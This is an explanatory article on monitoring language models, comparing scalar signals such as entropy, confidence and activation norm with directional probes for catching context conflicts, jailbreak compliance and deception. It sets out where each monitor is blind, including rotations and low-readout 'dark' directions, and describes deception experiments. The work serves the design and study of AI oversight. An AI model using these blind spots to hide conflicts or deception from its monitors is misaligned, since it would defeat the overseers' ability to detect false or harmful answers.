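# Why scalar signals can miss conflicts inside a language model, and what directional monitors add

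## The two kinds of monitor and the failures they look for

A language model is a program that continues a text one piece at a time. People who deploy one often run a monitor alongside it, a much smaller program that scores each answer and flags those likely to be false, harmful or deceptive. Some monitors use a scalar signal, a number that the model produces anyway, such as the probability of its own answer. Directional monitors instead take the model's internal state, a long list of numbers, and measure how far it lies along a direction that earlier examples have linked to a particular failure. The first kind needs little computation and no examples, but it can miss cases in which the model's answer conflicts with information in its internal state.

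In one such case, an exam question describes a young man who reaches the emergency department with a stab wound to the chest. His blood pressure is very low, his neck veins are swollen and his heart sounds are inaudible, but his breath sounds are normal. The right next step is pericardiocentesis, which drains the fluid pressing on the heart. Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, had a language model write a convincing article, with references, that instead recommends thoracentesis, a procedure on the space around the lung. They kept only questions that all five of their test models answered correctly at least 80% of the time with no article in the prompt. The right answer was therefore in the models' weights, the numbers set during training and fixed afterwards. On questions built this way, the models chose the article's answer more than half the time. Across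 all the multiple-choice tests, only about a third of responses mentioned a conflict.

Luo and colleagues did not record how confident the models were, but Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026) did so on a related task in *Faithfulness vs. Safety*. They replaced the treatment in real clinical-trial reports with something absurd or poisonous and computed the probability of each possible answer before the model answered. With the altered reports in the prompt, the probability concentrated on a single answer, and the probability of "uncertain" fell almost to zero. A monitor that flags only low-confidence answers would have missed these.

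### From a token to a probability

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up each token's vector (an ordered list of numbers) in a table. *Attractor Geometry of Transformer Memory* (Liang, Miikkulainen and Fiete, 2026) reports experiments on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small model whose vectors have 2,048 entries. At this stage, the vector for "capital" is the same whether the word means a city or money.

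The layers, 36 of them in that model, then change it by addition. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) writes the step as

$$h_i^{l} = h_i^{l-1} + a_i^{l} + f_i^{l}$$

where $h_i^{l}$ is the vector for token $i$ after layer $l$. The term $a_i^{l}$ comes from attention, which draws on the vectors of the other tokens so far, and $f_i^{l}$ comes from a feed-forward network, which works on the token's own vector. The vector $h_i^{l}$ is the activation, or hidden state, of that token at that layer. The running sum goes by the name of residual stream. Since each layer adds to what is already there, a stored fact and a contradicting claim from the prompt can sit in the same vector, unless some later layer cancels one of them.

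After the last layer the model rescales the vector (layer normalisation) and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, which has one column for every token in the vocabulary. Out come the logits, one score $z_j$ per token, and the softmax function turns these into probabilities:

$$p_j = \frac{e^{z_j}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

If the only candidates were the answer letters A, B and C, with logits 4, 2 and 1, their probabilities would be about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. The model then picks or samples a token, appends it to the text and starts again.

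### When the activations and the output disagree

A representational conflict occurs when a model's activations carry two incompatible pieces of information and only one of them drives the output. Three forms of this conflict matter for monitoring.

In the stab-wound case, the context contradicts a fact the model has stored, and the model produces one kind of hallucination, a fluent but false statement. Augenstein (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, calls this contradiction a context-memory conflict and distinguishes it from an intra-memory conflict, where the training text itself contained contradictory versions of a fact. *Context Copying Modulation* (2025) tests a simple case by stating in the prompt that Paris is the capital of Italy and checking whether the model repeats it. Models can follow a contrary context even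 on facts they hold with high certainty. In one setting of *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026), four of five models did so at least 94% of the time. Zhou, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *MedMisBench*, added one misleading sentence to each medical question, and mean accuracy fell from 71.1% to 38.0%.

There is some direct evidence that a conflict remains inside the model when its answer follows the prompt, though the answer alone does not prove this. *Steering Knowledge Selection Behaviours in LLMs via SAE-Based Representation Engineering* (2024) reports that a simple classifier could distinguish conflicting prompts from agreeing ones using the residual stream in the middle layers, and *Analysing the Residual Stream of Language Models Under Knowledge Conflicts* (2024) adds that the earliest layers hold no such signal. However, Augenstein's group found that conflicts are rare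 in documents that real search systems retrieve, and concluded that synthetic datasets overstate their effect.

The second form occurs in jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model comply with a request that its safety training would normally make it refuse. The activations represent the request as harmful, but the output complies. Mo and colleagues tested a similar case by asking models about mustard gas or heroin as a treatment. With no evidence supplied, the models sometimes answered "uncertain", and with fabricated trial evidence they mostly accepted the premise. That conflict still comes from a misleading document, whereas in a jailbreak the conflict is between the model's tendency to refuse and an instruction to comply, and need not involve a disputed fact.

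The third failure is deception, in which the model asserts something that its own activations mark as false. To call a false answer a lie, an experimenter needs some independent sign that the model had the truth available. *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) gets one by removing the system prompt, the role instruction and the reasoning from an answer the model has already given, then asking the same model in a fresh context how probable it is that the answer is correct. A low probability means that the model, under instruction, asserted something it rates as unlikely to be correct when the instruction is removed.

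Plain ignorance looks the same from outside and is a different problem. Liang and colleagues built a task that separates the two exactly. They trained a model on 1,600 invented identifiers, each with its own five-digit code. When the prompt supplies a different code for a trained identifier, two answers compete, and one of them is stored in the weights. When the prompt asks about an identifier that the model never saw, there is no stored code to compete, yet the model still produces five digits, often with confidence. A monitor can look for a contradiction in the first case. In the second it can at best notice that the activation lies far from those of any stored answer. (Liang and colleagues keep the word "hallucination" for the second case. Elsewhere it covers both.)

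A worse kind of ignorance occurs when the model has learned a misleading pattern. In *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) trained models on invented biographies in which surnames partly predicted attributes such as birthplace. When asked about an unfamiliar person, such a model can infer the birthplace from the surname and state it firmly. Nothing inside the model contradicts the answer. Wang and colleagues found that confidence measures and classifiers trained on activations both performed worse as the pattern grew stronger.

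### Scalar monitors

A scalar monitor sets a threshold on a ready-made number. The commonest is entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its next-token probabilities:

$$H = -\sum_j p_j \log p_j$$

Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability. For the letters A, B and C above, it is 0.52 (using natural logarithms), and the maximum, when all three are equally likely, is 1.10. Calculating it takes almost no extra computation because the model has already computed the probabilities, but the monitor needs access to them. Wang and colleagues had to leave entropy out for GPT-5 and DeepSeek V3, which they could reach only through a commercial interface. An answer also has many tokens, so whoever builds the monitor must decide which ones to count. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026) shows a typical trajectory in which entropy stays near zero at most tokens and jumps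 at a few, so an average over a long answer can hide a jump at the one token that mattered.

Maximum probability, $\max_j p_j$, is even simpler and takes the same amount of compute. It is 0.84 in the example. To compute a related signal, P(True), we show the model a finished answer, ask whether it is correct, and compare the probabilities of the replies "True" and "False": $P(\text{True}) = p_T/(p_T + p_F)$. This takes one more run of the model but doesn't require generating new text.

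Perplexity summarises a whole passage of $N$ tokens:

$$\text{PPL} = (q_1 \, q_2 \cdots q_N)^{-1/N}$$

where $q_t$ is the probability that the model gave to token number $t$ after reading the tokens before it. A passage in which every token had a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4. The passage can be the model's answer or the user's prompt, and in either case one run of the model over the text is enough.

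Semantic entropy is the expensive one. The monitor samples several answers to the same question, groups those that mean the same, and computes entropy over the groups:

$$H_{\text{sem}} = -\sum_c p(c) \log p(c)$$

where $p(c)$ can simply be the share of answers in group $c$. "Paris" and "It is Paris" count as one answer. If seven of ten samples agree on one meaning and three on another, the result is 0.61; if all ten agree it is zero, whether or not they are right. The price is one full generation per sample, plus a second model that judges whether two answers imply each other. The method targets answers that change from one sample to the next, and *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* stresses that steady, confident error is a separate phenomenon.

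The last scalar comes from inside the model. The norm is the length of the activation vector,

$$\|h\| = \sqrt{\sum_k h_k^2}$$

and costs one multiplication per entry, provided the operator can read activations at all. Other summaries of the vector exist. *Analysing the Residual Stream of Language Models Under Knowledge Conflicts* measured how unevenly its size is spread across the entries, and found a more skewed pattern in later layers when the model was about to answer from the context. So a number that needs no training can sometimes carry information about a conflict.

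### Directional and subspace monitors

A directional monitor needs labelled examples: activations from answers known to be bad and from answers known to be good, all taken at the same layer and the same position in the text. The simplest way to get a direction from them is to average each group and subtract:

$$w = \mu_{\text{bad}} - \mu_{\text{good}}$$

This is the difference-of-means direction. To score a new activation, the monitor takes the dot product $w \cdot h$, multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding the results. For vectors with 2,048 entries, this takes 2,048 multiplications, compared with roughly three billion for the model to process the token. Most of the effort in building the monitor goes into labeling the examples used to compute the direction.

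A linear probe finds its direction by training. In the usual version, logistic regression, it estimates

$$p(\text{bad} \mid h) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and training adjusts $w$ and $b$ until the estimates fit the labels. Subtraction of means uses only the centres of the two groups. A probe can also take account of how the groups spread and overlap, at the risk of fitting accidents of a small sample. Either method will happily pick up a difference in topic if the bad examples are all about medicine and the good ones about sport. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*, guard against this by pairing a right and a wrong answer to the same question.

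A subspace monitor uses $k$ directions, the columns of a matrix $W$, to compute $k$ coordinates, $z = W^{\top} h$, and applies a rule to them. Cho and colleagues choose the directions along which activation and label vary together most strongly, then compare $z$'s distance to the average for correct answers with its distance to the average for incorrect ones. The best number of directions ranged from two to eight across their 11 models. Running the monitor takes only $k$ times as much computation as using a single direction.

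Like a scalar monitor, a linear probe produces one number that is compared with a threshold, and Cho and colleagues describe both output confidence and the probe as scalar predictors. The monitors differ in how they compute that number. The norm treats every direction alike. For example, the vectors (3, 4) and (−3, 4) both have length 5, while a probe along the first axis scores them 3 and −3. Entropy is less clear-cut because it does depend on direction, since each logit is a dot product between the rescaled final vector and one column of the unembedding matrix. But training fitted those columns to predict the next token, and nobody chose them as directions that reveal a conflict.

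The number of directions a monitor reads also matters, for example when it is meant to detect deception. Suppose that one coordinate is +1 when a statement is true and −1 when it is false, and that a second is +1 when the model affirms the statement and −1 when it denies it. Honest answers are then at (+1, +1) and (−1, −1), and lies are at (−1, +1) and (+1, −1). Along any single direction, the two honest answers score $s$ and $-s$ and the two lies score $t$ and $-t$. Both pairs centre on zero, so no threshold puts the lies on one side and the honest answers on the other. The product of the two coordinates does separate them, because it is +1 for honest answers and −1 for lies.

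Extra directions do not help, though, if the final rule is only a weighted sum of the coordinates. If the weights are $v$, the sum is $v \cdot (W^{\top} h) = (Wv) \cdot h$, so the subspace monitor is equivalent to a monitor with the single direction $Wv$. A model may also have a direction that tracks the mismatch itself, as the 2024 work on knowledge conflicts suggests for misleading contexts, in which case one direction would be enough.

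### How to score a monitor

Comparisons between monitors mostly use the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that the monitor gives a random bad case a higher score than a random good one. For example, three bad answers with scores 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4 and four good ones with scores 0.7, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 form twelve pairs. The bad answer scores higher in ten of them, so the AUROC is 10/12, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5. A value below 0.5 means that the monitor tends to score good cases higher than bad ones, which can happen when a direction learned on one dataset points the wrong way on another. A probe that Cho and colleagues trained on one set of questions, for instance, scored between 0.18 and 0.47 on a second. Flipping the sign would turn 0.18 into 0.82, but knowing to flip it requires labels for the second set.

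AUROC averages over all thresholds, including many that no operator would use. The true-positive rate at 1% false positives is the share of bad cases a monitor catches when its threshold is set to flag 1% of good cases. The two measures can rank monitors differently. For example, suppose two monitors each score 1,000 good answers and 100 bad ones. Monitor A scores 20 of the good answers above every bad one and the other 980 below every bad one. Its AUROC is 0.98, yet a threshold that flags ten good answers catches no bad ones. Monitor B scores 50 of the bad answers above everything else and scatters the other 50 at random among the good. Its AUROC is about 0.75, but it catches half of the bad answers at the same false-positive rate.

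For a monitor that watches live traffic, the second measure is usually closer to what an operator needs. If 1,000 of a million conversations are bad, a monitor that catches half of them with a 1% false-positive rate will raise 500 correct flags and 9,990 false alarms, so about one flag in 21 will be correct.

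## What entropy, confidence and norm cannot register

A threshold on a number can separate two cases only if the number differs between them. A scalar monitor therefore misses any change in the model that leaves its number the same. The formula for the number determines which changes these are, and some representational conflicts produce them.

### What leaves entropy and confidence unchanged

Entropy is a sum over tokens, so it stays the same when two tokens exchange probabilities. In the earlier example, the answers A, B and C had probabilities of 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. If A and B exchange probabilities, the entropy is still 0.52 and the maximum probability is still 0.84, but the model now answers B. If A was right, the wrong answer now gets the same score as the right one did. Semantic entropy likewise stays the same when two meanings exchange probabilities. P(True) is an exception because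 it is the probability of one particular token, so it does change when "True" and "False" exchange probabilities.

Adding the same constant $c$ to every logit also has no effect, because the constant cancels in the softmax:

$$\frac{e^{z_j + c}}{\sum_k e^{z_k + c}} = \frac{e^c \, e^{z_j}}{e^c \sum_k e^{z_k}} = p_j$$

An activation can also move a long way while the logits hardly move. Singular value decomposition of the unembedding matrix gives a set of perpendicular directions in activation space, each with a number $s_i$. Moving the normalised activation a distance $\delta$ along direction $i$ changes the list of logits by a vector of length $s_i \delta$. When $s_i$ is close to zero, the logits barely change, so entropy and maximum probability barely change either. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, found that in GPT-2 Small $s_i$ is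 almost zero for about a dozen of the 768 directions. *Context Copying Modulation* counts 96 such directions out of 4,096 in Llama-3-8B.

*Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks* (2024) calls the content of these directions "dark signals" and links it to attention sinks, tokens that receive a large share of the attention regardless of their meaning. In *What LLMs Do in the Shadows*, Kuleshova, Volodichev and colleagues (2026) tested whether the same directions help a model use its prompt. They gave Qwen3-8B passages that contradict a known fact, took the 5% of directions that the output layer reads least, and shuffled that part of the activations among the tokens in layers 20 to 23. They then rescaled every vector to its original length. The share of questions on which the model preferred the passage's answer fell from 0.88 to 0.22. Shuffling a different set of directions, matched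 for damage to ordinary text prediction, lowered it only to 0.81. Scores on yes/no questions about cities, asked without a passage, barely changed (1.0 before, 0.99 after). In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the share preferring the passage's answer fell less, from 0.83 to 0.65.

Later layers use directions to which the output layer is barely sensitive, and can change the answer based on the information there. But anything left along those directions after the last layer hardly affects the probabilities, unless it changes the length of the vector. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (Guda, 2026) measured this imbalance in 18 models with 7 to 120 billion parameters. On prompts that call for a one-token answer, the region most closely tied to the predicted token had fewer than 20 effective dimensions out of several thousand. Intervening on the rest of the space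 still disrupted the models' output.

### Rotation, normalisation and length

The norm has a simpler blind spot. A rotation is a matrix $R$ with $R^{\top}R = I$, so

$$\|Rh\|^2 = h^{\top} R^{\top} R \, h = h^{\top} h = \|h\|^2$$

In its pure form, the norm-preserving failure is a rotation of the activation. A rotation of any size changes the activation's direction but leaves its norm the same.

Changes that are not exact rotations can be nearly as hard to detect from the norm. If a shift is perpendicular to the activation and a tenth as long, the activation turns by 5.7 degrees but its norm grows by only 0.5%, since $\sqrt{1 + 0.1^2} \approx 1.005$. Consistent with this, Aparin and Gaintseva (2026) found in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* that probes given only the norm stayed near chance on truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity.

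The model itself discards length at many points. In most current designs, each sublayer (an attention step or a feed-forward network) receives a normalised copy of the residual stream. The usual version, which Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, introduced as RMSNorm, divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries and multiplies each entry by a learned weight $\gamma$:

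$$\text{RMSNorm}(h) = \gamma \odot \frac{\sqrt{d}\, h}{\|h\|}$$

Here $d$ is the number of entries and $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication. Replacing $h$ with $2h$ doubles the top and bottom of the fraction, so the result is the same. According to *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm* (2024), the division sets every vector's length to $\sqrt{d}$, which is 64 for 4,096 entries. The learned weights then stretch the sphere of vectors with this length into a fixed ellipsoid. *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) proves that every output lies on this ellipsoid. A sublayer therefore produces the same output for two activations that differ only in length.

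Length matters again when the model adds that output back to the residual stream, because the addition uses the original vector and not the normalised copy. If an update $u$ is perpendicular to $h$, it turns the activation by an angle $\theta$ with

$$\tan \theta = \frac{\|u\|}{\|h\|}$$

A perpendicular update of length 5 turns an activation of length 5 by 45 degrees, but turns one of length 50 by less than 6 degrees. Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks*, point out that a sublayer cannot correct for this difference token by token, because normalisation has already removed the activation's length from its input.

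The effect grows with depth. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, found that the residual stream in Llama 3.1 70B grew rapidly. The layers' contributions relative to the stream dropped sharply around the middle and recovered only in the last few layers. Researchers disagree about whether this is a defect. *LayerRoPE* (2026) argues from 16 trained models that the growth reflects a learned code for depth in the normalisation weights, and that stability depends on each layer being able to scale what it reads and writes.

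*How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?* (2026) trained a model with only normalisation and attention, and no residual stream, and it easily became insensitive to the scale of its input. In a full transformer, the residual stream restored the dependence on scale, and the model partly compensated by producing attention outputs longer than the vectors they were added to. The norm therefore carries some information about how easily later layers can change an activation's direction, but none about what that direction is.

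### Entropy neurons

The final activation is normalised just before the unembedding matrix, so scaling the whole vector up or down does not change the logits. Adding length only in directions to which the matrix gives little weight does change them, and can therefore affect confidence, because the normalisation then shrinks the vector's other components.

Suppose the final activation lies entirely in directions the output layer reads, and produces the logits 4, 2 and 1 from the earlier example. A component then adds a perpendicular vector in an unread direction, long enough to double the norm. Normalisation halves the readable part, so the logits become 2, 1 and 0.5. The probabilities go from 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04 to 0.63, 0.23 and 0.14, and the entropy rises from 0.52 to 0.91. The ranking of the answers does not change.

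Stolfo and colleagues found neurons that do this in models from GPT-2 to LLaMA2 7B. (A neuron here is one entry in the intermediate vector of a feed-forward network, with a fixed direction that it writes into the residual stream.) They ablated single neurons in GPT-2 Small by replacing each one's activity with its average, once while letting the normalisation respond and once while holding its scale fixed. Fixing the scale made little difference to the effect of ablating random neurons on the model's prediction error, but it made the effect much smaller for the six entropy neurons, so most of their influence ran through the normalisation. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, confirmed this by removing the normalisation from GPT-2 Medium and retraining it briefly. Ablating the same kind of neuron then had no effect, and the model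 had become overconfident, with average entropy down from 2.86 to 2.53.

The neurons seem to work as a hedge. When GPT-2 Small read a 100-token passage twice, it predicted the second copy with high confidence. Stolfo and colleagues lowered the entropy there by up to a further 70% by holding one neuron at its earlier average. On ordinary text, that neuron made correct predictions slightly worse but reduced the penalty for confident errors. Entropy therefore reflects a general damping of confidence as well as competition between particular answers, so a change in the damping can move a case across a monitor's threshold even when no answer has gained on another.

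Since copying from earlier text activates entropy neurons, they may also help decide conflicts between the prompt and stored knowledge. *Context Copying Modulation* tested this on its false statements about capitals, languages and products by ablating the entropy neurons of five models, including 12 neurons in Phi-1.5. The ablation shifted some answers towards copying the prompt, but the source of the answer changed for only 0.1% to 1.0% of all prompts, depending on the model. This effect was still larger than that of about 99% of random sets of neurons in Phi-1.5 and Llama-3-8B, and 91% in Mistral-7B.

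The clearest shift was in answers that had matched neither the prompt nor the stored fact. In Llama-3-8B, 6.2% of these became copies of the prompt, compared with 0.2% when random neurons were ablated. In Phi-1.5, the figures were 2.5% and 0.3%. Answers from stored knowledge seldom changed. In Llama-3-8B, only 0.5% did, fewer than with random neurons, although in Mistral-7B 2.2% did, compared with 0.6% for random neurons. Scaling all logits by the same positive factor cannot change which token ranks first, so the changed answers must come from side effects, such as the small influence that the ablated neurons still have on individual logits. These neurons therefore affect how confident a model appears much more than whether it answers from the prompt or from stored knowledge.

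### Four states that every scalar scores alike

A toy model with two coordinates brings these blind spots together. Let $x$ stand for what the model asserts and $y$ for what it knows, with positive values meaning answer A and negative values answer B. The output layer reads only $x$, and the probability of answer A is

$$P(A) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-4x}}$$

In two states the coordinates agree, and in two they conflict.

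| State | $x$ | $y$ | Norm | $P(A)$ | Top probability | Entropy (bits) | $xy$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement on A | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.917 | 0.917 | 0.41 | 0.48 |
| Agreement on B | −0.6 | −0.8 | 1 | 0.083 | 0.917 | 0.41 | 0.48 |
| Asserts A, knows B | 0.6 | −0.8 | 1 | 0.917 | 0.917 | 0.41 | −0.48 |
| Asserts B, knows A | −0.6 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.083 | 0.917 | 0.41 | −0.48 |

Norm, top probability and entropy are the same in all four rows, so each has an AUROC of 0.5 for detecting conflict. They stay the same because going from the first row to the third is a rotation along a coordinate that the output layer does not use, and going from A to B only swaps two probabilities.

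Reading a single direction does not help either, for the same reason as in the earlier example of honest answers and lies. The agreement states score $s$ and $-s$ along it, and the conflict states score $t$ and $-t$. The AUROC is the fraction of conflict-agreement pairs in which the conflict state scores higher, with ties counting as half. If $t$ is greater than $s$, then $-t$ is less than $-s$, so one of those two pairs is ranked correctly and the other is not. The same holds for $t$ against $-s$ and $-t$ against $s$. Two of the four pairs are therefore ranked correctly, whatever the direction, and the AUROC is exactly 0.5. A linear probe on this model would do no better than guessing, however many examples it had. The product $xy$ again separates the classes perfectly.

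Conflict here is a relation between two coordinates, neither of which has an unusual value on its own.

The proof assumes that both kinds of conflict occur equally often and that the monitor flags everything above a single threshold. If the only lie in the training data were the one in the third row, the direction $(0.8, -0.6)$ would appear to work perfectly, scoring that lie 0.96 and both agreement states 0. But it scores the opposite lie −0.96, below every honest answer, so the monitor would miss it. An evaluation that included only the third-row lie would not reveal this failure. A monitor that flagged large scores of either sign would catch both lies, but the standard linear probe flags only scores above its threshold.

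With an ordinary threshold, one direction can detect both kinds of conflict only if the model has already computed a feature for disagreement. Two neurons in a feed-forward network are enough to do this. They can compute the positive and negative parts of $0.8x - 0.6y$, and if both write into the same new direction, the result is 0.96 for either conflict and 0 for either agreement. A linear probe on the next layer could then read that direction alone. The earlier classifiers that distinguished conflicting prompts from agreeing ones suggest that some models do something like this.

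### A shift in 4,096 dimensions

In two dimensions a badly chosen direction still picks up part of most changes. In a real model it picks up almost nothing. The cosine between two directions is the share of a step along one that shows up as a step along the other. For two random directions in $d$ dimensions it averages zero, with a standard deviation of

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{d}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{4096}} = \frac{1}{64} \approx 0.016$$

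To see why, we can rotate the axes so that the first direction lies along the first axis. The cosine is then the first entry of the second direction, a vector of length 1. The squares of its 4,096 entries add up to 1, so each square averages 1/4,096.

In a space with $d = 4{,}096$ dimensions, a shift of length 10 along one direction changes the score along an unrelated direction by about 0.16, which ordinary variation between prompts can easily hide. Adding random directions helps slowly, because $k$ of them capture only about $\sqrt{k/d}$ of a shift's length. Eight directions capture 4%, and capturing half takes 1,024. The advantage of a directional monitor therefore depends on the labelled examples used to choose its direction. A monitor trained to detect harmful requests may hardly respond to a false answer about geography.

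A cosine of 0.016 is the level to expect when two failures have nothing in common. Related failures can have much larger cosines, because trained directions are not random and activations do not spread evenly over all dimensions.

### What the data-processing inequality proves

Information theory has a general result that seems to settle the matter in favour of reading activations. Let $C$ be the label to detect (conflict or no conflict), $h$ the activation, and $s$ a score that depends on $h$ alone. The data-processing inequality then states that

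$$I(C; s) \le I(C; h)$$

where $I$, the mutual information, is the number of bits by which one quantity reduces the uncertainty about another. No calculation on $h$ can add information about $C$. In the toy model, with all four states equally likely, the full activation carries 1 bit about conflict, which is everything there is to learn. Entropy, top probability and norm carry 0 bits. So does $x$ alone, and so does $y$ alone.

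However, the product $xy$ is also a single number, and it carries the whole bit. The inequality shows that a scalar can lose information, but not that it loses the information a monitor needs. The best possible detector, the probability of conflict given the activation, is itself a scalar. The inequality also applies to directional monitors, which reduce thousands of entries to a single score.

Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026), in *What do your logits know?*, measured how much information is lost in practice. They showed vision-language models a scene of coloured shapes and asked for a one-word answer to whether it contained, say, a blue sphere. They then trained linear probes to recover details of the scene. In Qwen3-VL-8B, a probe on the best layer's activations identified the object's colour with an accuracy of 0.85. A probe on the top two logits, for "yes" and "no", reached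 0.14, compared with 0.12 for guessing.

Most of that loss comes from keeping only two numbers. With as many logits as the model has layers, about 30 to 40, accuracy was back at 0.84. In a test imitating a commercial interface that reveals only the 20 highest logits, accuracy was between 0.37 and 0.48. An operator without access to activations can therefore train a probe on the logits to recover some of the information lost in computing entropy. These results are for the colour of a sphere, and the output layer may preserve information about a representational conflict better or worse.

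The inequality compares a score only with the data used to compute it, which also limits its use in comparing real monitors. Output entropy depends on the activations of many tokens, because attention mixes them, so it can carry information missing from the single middle-layer activation that a probe reads. P(True) comes from another run of the model on a new prompt and may add further information.

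Mutual information also counts everything any method could extract, while a linear probe extracts only what a weighted sum reveals. Suppose the monitor must detect ignorance rather than conflict, and an ignorant model is in the state (0.1, 0.1) or (−0.1, −0.1), while a knowledgeable one is in either agreement state. Both pairs centre on zero, so every linear projection again has an AUROC of 0.5. Entropy separates them perfectly, at 0.97 bits for the ignorant model and 0.41 for the knowledgeable one, and so does the norm. The directional monitor therefore fails where both scalars succeed, even though the activation it reads contains more information than they do.

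### When a scalar is enough

Strictly, a scalar is sufficient if, once it is known, knowing the full activation would not change the probability of failure. The data-processing inequality then holds with equality. An operator can accept a weaker scalar if it separates good cases from bad ones well enough to catch the required share of failures at a tolerable false-positive rate.

Entropy meets that standard when the losing side of a conflict still affects the output. Suppose the four states stay the same, but the output layer reads both coordinates, including the one that represents the model's knowledge, so that $P(A)$ is the logistic function of $2x + 2y$. The agreement states now have a top probability of 0.94 and an entropy of 0.32 bits. In the conflict states, the two coordinates nearly cancel, so the top probability drops to 0.60 and the entropy rises to 0.97 bits. Entropy now distinguishes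 every conflict state from the agreement states, which it did not do before, even though the activations are identical and only the output layer has changed.

A single number can also be sufficient if it is computed from the relevant directions. Kuleshova and colleagues divide the length of the part of the activation that the output layer barely uses by the length of the whole activation. Two activations with the same norm can differ in this ratio. When the researchers enlarged that part and kept the norm fixed, models followed the passage more often, and when they shrank it, less often. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the gain peaked at a small enlargement and then declined. The ratio needs no labelled direction because the subspace comes from the unembedding matrix, but choosing the layer and the number of directions still requires a small validation set.

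Finally, the number has to track the failure on all the inputs the monitor is used on. Output confidence stopped tracking it on the altered trial reports, and a learned direction can stop tracking it on a new set of questions.

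## Experiments that separate direction from length

A norm monitor cannot detect a rotation, but this matters only if models store meaning in an activation's direction and not its length. Researchers cannot determine this by algebra alone, so they have tested it by training probes on direction and length separately, and by changing one while holding the other fixed.

### Probes with and without length

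Any activation is the product of its norm and a vector of length 1 that points the same way:

$$h = \|h\| \cdot \frac{h}{\|h\|}$$

Aparin and Gaintseva trained one linear probe on the raw activation $h$, one on the length-1 vector and one on the norm alone. They did this for seven models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 1 to 70 billion parameters, and for four datasets. TruthfulQA has true and false answers to questions that invite common misconceptions, CivilComments has online comments rated for toxicity, and SST-2 and IMDB have positive and negative film reviews. The results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-it, in per cent correct, were:

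| Dataset | Llama, raw | Llama, length 1 | Llama, norm only | Gemma, raw | Gemma, length 1 | Gemma, norm only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 81.6 | 81.1 | 53.8 | 57.6 | 58.4 | 51.7 |
| CivilComments | 84.0 | 83.9 | 53.1 | 65.9 | 65.0 | 46.6 |
| SST-2 | 92.5 | 92.4 | 53.4 | 71.6 | 71.0 | 48.8 |
| IMDB | 88.5 | 88.4 | 47.9 | 75.4 | 74.5 | 51.1 |

Discarding the length changed accuracy by at most 0.9 points across all 28 combinations of model and dataset. Probes that used only the length scored between 45% and 58%, close to chance.

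Gemma is a useful check because its norms vary so much. At the last token of the prompt, their standard deviation was 53% of their mean, compared with 6% to 9% in the other six models. Despite this extra variation, a norm probe did no better in Gemma. However, Gemma's raw probes were also the weakest, so there was less for any probe to detect. A linear probe on a single number can also only set a threshold, so it would miss a concept that made some activations unusually long and others unusually short.

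Length sometimes carries information. Vardhan and Teja (2026), in *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations*, trained similar probes to identify a word's part of speech in Pythia-410M, a small model with 1,024-entry activations. The probes were 82.3% accurate with the full activation, 81.6% with only its direction, and 29.7% with only its length. Guessing would be 16.7% accurate.

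### Changing one and holding the other fixed

A probe shows what someone can read from an activation, but the model may not use it. Aparin and Gaintseva therefore also steered their models, which means changing activations while the model runs in order to change its behaviour. Let $s$ be the difference-of-means direction for a concept, scaled to length 1. Let $v$ be the direction of whatever remains of the activation after removing its part along $s$. They replaced each activation three quarters of the way through the model with

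$$h' = \beta \, \|h\| \left( \gamma s + \sqrt{1 - \gamma^2} \, v \right)$$

Here $\gamma$ sets an activation's angle to the concept direction $s$, and $\beta$ sets its length. At $\gamma = 0.7$, every activation is about 46 degrees from $s$, whatever its length.

At that angle and with the activations' length unchanged, the models' perplexity on Wikipedia text averaged 151.8 times its normal value. Making the activations 1.2 times as long lowered this to 83.5 times, and that length gave the lowest perplexity in all 70 runs. The effect on the concept, such as the share of continuations that were positive, hardly depended on length. At any angle, it varied by at most 2.5 percentage points across the four lengths tested, which ranged from 0.9 to 1.2 times the original.

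A model with 83 times its normal perplexity is still badly broken, so this result concerns extreme interventions. At $\gamma = 0.1$, the extra length made almost no difference (1.12 times normal perplexity, compared with 1.10). Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that a longer activation leaves more room for information other than the steered concept. Alternatively, later layers may change the direction of a longer activation less, so the extra length limits how strongly they react to the disturbance. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

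Comparing the damage from changing direction with the damage from changing length raises a further problem, because the two changes have different units. For an activation of length 20, a 30-degree rotation moves the tip of the vector by 10.4, whereas a 10% stretch moves it by only 2. If the rotation did more damage, the reason might be only that it was a larger change. Vardhan and Teja corrected for this by fixing the distance moved, $\delta$. To move an activation by $\delta$ they either multiplied it by

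$$\alpha = 1 \pm \frac{\delta}{\|h\|}$$

or rotated it in a random direction through the angle

$$\theta = \arccos\left(1 - \frac{\delta^2}{2\|h\|^2}\right)$$

For a length of 20 and $\delta = 5$, this means stretching or shrinking the vector by 25%, or turning it by 14.4 degrees.

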